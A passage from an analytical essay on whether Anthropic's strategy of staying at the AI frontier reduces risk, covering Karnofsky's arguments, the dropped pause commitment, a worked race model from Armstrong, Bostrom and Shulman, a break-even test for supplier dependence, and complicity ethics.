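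He therefore rejects the popular comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which every party would prefer that all show restraint but each gains by abandoning it. If tigers attack you and you fight back, he says, you haven't betrayed an agreement with them. Yet Anthropic blames "a collective action problem" for the looser commitments in its safety framework, which Karnofsky helped to rewrite. The two positions are compatible if the danger depends on what every developer does but only some of them want restraint.

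The people making this forecast have helped it come true, which weakens the premise. Anthropic says its founding team worked out how reliably models improve with size and led the training of GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT. Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, complained in his notes on *Core views* that Anthropic never discussed how its actions would affect other labs. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, suggested that restraint might have spread between about 2019 and 2021, when there were only a few serious developers and their leaders were all worried.

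Karnofsky accepted part of this. He thinks a withdrawal ten years ago would have caused a longer delay than one today, though still a moderate one, and he doubts that anyone would have used the time well. The premise is more convincing as a reason for Anthropic to stay than as a reason for having started. It is also more convincing now partly because people worried about AI started AI companies.

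Karnofsky also predicted that he would not end up with "egg on my face" by learning that the leading developers secretly wished for a slowdown, and he named Musk and Mark Zuckerberg as people he did not expect to feel that way. Fourteen months later, Musk endorsed Amodei's plan to pace development, while Zuckerberg rejected it. Musk gave up very little by endorsing the plan, so his endorsement is only modest evidence against Karnofsky's prediction. Slowing his own training would be stronger evidence.

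### How close to the frontier research has to be

Anthropic gave four reasons why safety researchers need large models. The worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as having models debate each other, work only with large models. Researchers need to see how their methods hold up as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will probably require experiments on large models. Anthropic added in a footnote that paying to use another company's model is not enough, because researchers have to develop a model themselves to retrain it or study its internal workings.

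These are good reasons to have a large model, but weaker reasons to have the best one or to sell it. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing it. In 2023 it feared being stuck with systems "far behind the frontier", but a company a few months behind would not be in that position.

This kind of restraint is harder now because Anthropic needs customers' money to meet its commitments. In 2022, investors could pay for a model without expecting it to earn much straight away. The need for research models has since led to a need for sales, which require still more suppliers.

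Some researchers work without owning a frontier model, such as those at METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. A METR staff member argued in the discussion below Karnofsky's essay that an independent organisation can find problems that companies have missed and can act as a counterweight to them. If Amodei keeps his September promise to give outside evaluators the access that employees have, Anthropic's footnote will apply to fewer kinds of research. But outsiders would still need a developer's permission, and someone would still have to build the model. The second premise therefore supports having at least one cooperative company near the frontier, but it doesn't establish that the company must lead.

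### Influence over rivals and rules

Karnofsky described three ways for a frontier company to reduce risk beyond its own models. It can reduce the burden of safety measures enough that competitors adopt them. It can attract good staff by being responsible, which pushes competitors to become more responsible. And it can inform the public about what powerful models do in tests and in ordinary use.

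Of the arguments for staying at the frontier, the claim that other developers adopt safety methods created there has the best record, although people disagree about what that record shows. Developers everywhere now train models on human ratings of their answers, a method safety researchers helped create. Critics reply that it spread because it made models more useful and therefore easier to sell. The classifiers Anthropic built against weapons-related requests are a better example, since they add cost and mainly prevent misuse.

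Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that most of the AI regulation that had passed or looked likely to pass borrowed heavily from companies' safety frameworks. But in his 2026 essay, he writes that in his experience policymakers care enormously about which safety practices are feasible without slowing the industry down, and that no government has come close to requiring ambitious protections or a pause. A leading company can thus help turn a safety practice into law when it wouldn't slow the industry down, but has much less influence over practices that would.

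A leader's example can also weaken norms. One critic of the essay objected that Anthropic was treating political will as beyond its influence, when Amodei could help create it by saying publicly that a pause is possible and desirable. Anthropic moved towards this in June 2026 by calling for a slowdown. The call might have been more persuasive if the company had not dropped its own promise to pause four months earlier.

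### Caution when it is expensive

In 2023 Anthropic planned to commit, in a way outsiders could check, to building models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. If safety turned out to be practically unsolvable, it planned to "sound the alarm" so that the world could stop dangerous AI. The safety framework it published that September included the commitment on safety standards, but the February 2026 rewrite of the framework removed the commitment to pause.

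Karnofsky regrets that the original framework so strongly suggested a promise to pause even if competitors did not. He says he always saw these policies as drafts for regulation, with an escape clause for cases where careless competitors press ahead. He thinks Anthropic would be wrong to give up its place at the frontier for a pause that barely reduced the danger.

Several people in the discussion felt misled. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to act differently. Another said people had made career decisions because of the policy. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. Williams and Freund, who assessed the new policy from outside, had a "rather negative" first reaction but noted that Anthropic was not lowering any existing protection.

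The frontier argument also has a logical problem, because it will always provide a reason not to pause. If a company's good influence depends on being at the frontier, any pause long enough to matter will threaten that influence. Karnofsky, speaking for himself, offers a partial answer. He would stop if an AI could cause unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask whether a pause would move governments and competitors or just make the company look ridiculous.

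The unclear case is probably more likely, and in that case his test requires people with a stake in the outcome to make a political judgement under pressure. He has a private document on the circumstances that would justify a pause. If he published it before those circumstances arose, outsiders could compare Anthropic's decisions with it.

Matuschak also objected that founders, funders and employees all face enormous incentives to accelerate, and that *Core views* did not explain why Anthropic would resist them. Anthropic risked several billion dollars in sales when it refused the Pentagon's terms, which is evidence that it sometimes will. But a long pause would cost far more, and it would help competitors in a way that refusing the Pentagon did not.

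### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model that makes the first and fourth premises easier to examine. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

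A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, 0.8 and 0.6, and have an enmity of 0.5. If the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.2, and the weaker team can win by choosing just under 0.4. Winning is worth almost 0.4 to the weaker team, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it cuts its safety level and overtakes the leader.

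The leader responds by cutting its own safety. When its safety reaches 0.4, the weaker team would have to go below 0.2 to win, which would make winning worth less than 0.2 to that team. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The weaker team no longer gains by overtaking, so the race settles there, with a 60% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety is the capability gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the gap were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the leader's safety would fall to 0.2 and the chance of disaster would rise to 80%.

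More teams usually make things worse, because the best two are likely to be closer together. With μ = 1, the average gap between them is one third for two teams and one sixth for five. The table shows the chance of disaster for μ = 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
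|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams have no information about capabilities, which surprised the model's creators. A team that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind has less reason to gamble. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

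The model has a single round and a single winner, and assumes that every team understands the danger. Armstrong and colleagues suggest refinements, such as varying the level of enmity between teams, adding uncertainty about capabilities, and having the race unfold step by step. Dropping the assumption that every team understands the danger matters most for the frontier argument.

In the earlier example, the teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. If the leader refuses to cut its safety below 1, a rival that weighs the danger will win by setting its own safety just under 0.8, because it has no reason to cut further. A rival that ignores the danger will set its safety to 0 whatever the leader does.

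| The rival | Chance of disaster if the leader competes | Chance of disaster if the leader keeps full safety and loses |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs the danger | 60% | 20% |
| Ignores the danger | Just over 80% | 100% |

A cautious leader makes the world safer by letting a rival win if that rival weighs the danger. If the rival ignores the danger, the leader makes the world safer by winning, even though it has to drop almost all of its precautions. Karnofsky and his critics disagree mainly about which kind of rival developers face. He thinks several developers resemble the second kind, while his critics think competitors are cutting corners partly because of pressure from companies like Anthropic. Real companies probably fall between the two, and what they did after a competitor slowed down would be better evidence of where than what their leaders say.

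A second change to the model helps Anthropic's case. Suppose researchers find a way to halve how much each unit of safety slows a team down, and every team adopts it. The leader can then have twice as much safety for the same gap. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its safety would rise from 0.2 to 0.4. Karnofsky hopes for this kind of progress, which would make safety measures practical enough for other companies to adopt. It could work whether or not the company that found the method wins.

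### A break-even test for dependence

The race model leaves out suppliers, but a simpler calculation can include them. The values of A, B and *p* below are invented for illustration.

Suppose a cautious developer that joins the race adds A percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe by speeding up progress and putting pressure on competitors. Suppose also that it would remove B points if it were free to act on its caution when it mattered most. If *p* is the chance that it stays free, joining lowers the risk only when *p* × B is greater than A.

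| Risk added by joining (A) | Risk removed if free to act (B) | Chance of staying free needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 10 points | 20% |
| 5 points | 10 points | 50% |
| 2 points | 4 points | 50% |
| 5 points | 4 points | Impossible, since it would have to exceed 100% |

The race model gives one possible value for A. With everyone informed, an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, adding a fifth team raises the chance of disaster from 61% to 67%, so A is 6 percentage points and B would have to be larger. But the model assumes the fifth team is no more careful than the others, and different assumptions would give a very different number.

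A new supplier can change *p* in two opposite ways. Say a developer has a 60% chance of still being at the frontier when it matters and, if it is, a 50% chance of being free to act. Then *p* is 30%. A large computing contract might raise the chance of being at the frontier to 90% but lower the chance of being free to act to 40%, because the developer must keep selling to pay for the contract. That brings *p* to 36%, so the contract helps. If the chance of being free to act falls to 30% instead, *p* drops to 27% and the developer would have done better without the contract. Buying from a rival can also increase A, as Anthropic's payments to SpaceX may do if they fund a stronger Grok.

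The formula leaves out several important factors, including the active harm a developer may do if it loses its freedom, for example by making a reckless race look respectable. If that harm adds C points, the break-even chance becomes (A + C) ÷ (B + C). With A at 2, B at 10 and C at 3, it rises from 20% to about 38%.

Developers may also be least free to act cautiously when caution would do the most good. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In the mild one, caution would remove 4 points of risk, and the developer has a 90% chance of being free to act. In the severe one, caution would remove 16 points, but so much money is at stake that the chance is only 20%. The expected benefit is the average of 3.6 and 3.2, or 3.4 points. Multiplying the average risk reduction (10 points) by the average chance (55%) gives 5.5 points instead. If joining adds 4 points of risk, someone who used that figure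 would wrongly conclude that joining was worthwhile.

Joining the AI race is a different decision from staying in it. Anthropic can't undo any acceleration it has already caused, so only the risk it will add from now on counts against staying. That makes staying easier to justify, but a company could use the same reasoning to justify each new contract while the contracts together left the world worse off.

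### When the money would go to someone worse

Even if a deal's benefits outweigh its harms, developers still face the question of whether it is moral to help a supplier or investor that does wrong. They can easily answer that someone else would have taken the deal.

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin developed a theory of complicity for aid workers who face similar choices. Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, define complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits, where the contribution causes or could help cause the wrong. It comes in degrees. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their 2013 book, gives their formula for blame:

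blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether people act voluntarily and know what they are contributing to. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit but not responsible, and so bears no blame. A developer that would fall behind without a deal is under pressure, but it isn't coerced as the teller is. It can be blameworthy even if it doesn't share the wrongdoer's purpose.

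The formula applies only if the other party is doing something wrong. Whether SpaceX does wrong by training Grok is debatable. Running turbines without permits or pollution controls is more clearly wrong, because the people who breathed the exhaust had no say in it.

The excuse that "someone else would have rented the computers" is a claim about contribution. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, tests such excuses with an imaginary retailer that sells dresses made by enslaved children. The retailer has a million buyers and would change its plans only if fewer than 10,000 people bought the dresses, so no single purchase makes a difference. Katz argues that each buyer still contributes, just as each of four voters helps pass a measure that needed only three votes. But he thinks such contributions are very small and won't usually make the purchase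 wrong overall.

SpaceX would certainly notice if Anthropic, its largest customer, left, whereas a huge store wouldn't notice losing one shopper. Another of Katz's examples fits better, in which a trader with a small stall might change his production after losing one customer. Anthropic's replaceability lowers its share of the blame but doesn't remove it.

Lepora and Goodin also consider how easily a contributor can reverse what it has done. Anthropic can end its SpaceX leases by giving notice after the initial periods, but it can't easily take back shares from a Gulf state fund or stop the fund from profiting when it sells them.

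A developer has a stronger defence if it claims that the money or computers would otherwise go to someone worse. It then admits its contribution but holds that refusing would do more harm. Lepora and Goodin accept that this can be true. An aid agency may have to supply a warlord to feed people who would otherwise starve, and it may be right to do so. But they insist that the lesser evil is still an evil. A review of their book, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, says that those who choose it have "a case to answer", and notes that some readers will find the approach too focused on consequences.

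Two differences weaken the comparison with aid workers. First, an aid agency can count the people it feeds, while Anthropic is weighing present harms against a future reduction in risk that it can't measure. Second, any developer can use the same defence. Each may sincerely believe that its competitors are worse, in which case every supplier will find willing customers.

How a developer acts after accepting the dependence also matters. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) applies Lepora and Goodin's theory to fertility clinics that push unproven treatments. They argue that a complicit doctor owes a meaningful response, such as challenging the practice, reducing their part in it, or openly justifying that part while raising concerns.

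By that standard, Anthropic has done better on the Gulf than on Memphis. In his memo, Amodei admitted the harm of taking Gulf money, although the memo became public only because someone leaked it. Anthropic has announced nothing comparable about the turbines. Making pollution controls a condition of renewing its leases would be a meaningful response.

### Other ways to be cautious

A developer that rejects the frontier argument still has to choose what to do instead, and each alternative has a cost of its own.

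| Alternative | What it preserves | What it gives up | Who it still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research without building frontier models | Neutrality, with little effect on the race | Control over the newest models | Donors, and developers that grant access |
| Building advanced AI but selling nothing until it is safe | Freedom from customers and release dates | Revenue, and lessons from wide use | Investors and computing suppliers |
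| Public compute | Independence from suppliers that sell rival models | Speed, and probably scale | The government that owns the machines |
| Binding rules for all developers | A race in which caution doesn't cost a developer its place | The ability to act alone and at once | Legislators, inspectors and other governments |

Even Karnofsky thinks outside research can do as much good as work inside a company. He told 80,000 Hours that non-profits have an advantage in politics because people see them as neutral, and that his marriage meant he could never be seen that way. Outside researchers still need somebody to build the models they study, so this route suits some people and organisations but can't replace every developer.

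Ilya Sutskever tried the second alternative. After leaving OpenAI in 2024, he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell no products until it had built a safe AI far more capable than people. A company without products loses no sales when it delays, which removes much of the pressure that Anthropic faces. But it depends on investors for all its money, and they may become impatient after years without revenue. It also learns less about how its models behave when millions of people use them.

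With public compute, a government would own data centres and let researchers or developers use them. This would deal directly with the problem of suppliers that are also rivals. But few governments would pay for a machine big enough to train frontier models just to support safety research. A smaller one could still support work on models somewhat behind the frontier. The developer would also depend on a government instead of a company, and Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic shows that a government can be the less cautious party.

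Anthropic and Karnofsky say that binding rules would be better than relying on careful companies. Anthropic's safety framework recommends that third parties oversee all relevant frontier developers, decide which ones must make a case that their models are safe, and judge whether that case is good enough. It also recommends that countries align their standards so that developers don't drift towards the weakest.

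In the race model, if a rule kept every team's safety at 0.8 or above, the chance of disaster could not exceed 20%, however close the race. The hard part is enforcement, because a developer that escapes the rule could overtake those that obey it. A rule also needs political support, which Karnofsky found disappointingly scarce when he wrote his essay in early 2026.

Karnofsky believes staying at the frontier can help with this too. He argues that the leader in a race is the most credible party to offer a draw, since nobody can accuse it of wanting one because it is losing. That is a good reason for a cautious company to stay near the front, provided it can afford the draw. Anthropic could prepare by negotiating contracts that reduce its minimum payments to suppliers during a legally required slowdown, which would also make its calls for a slowdown easier to believe.
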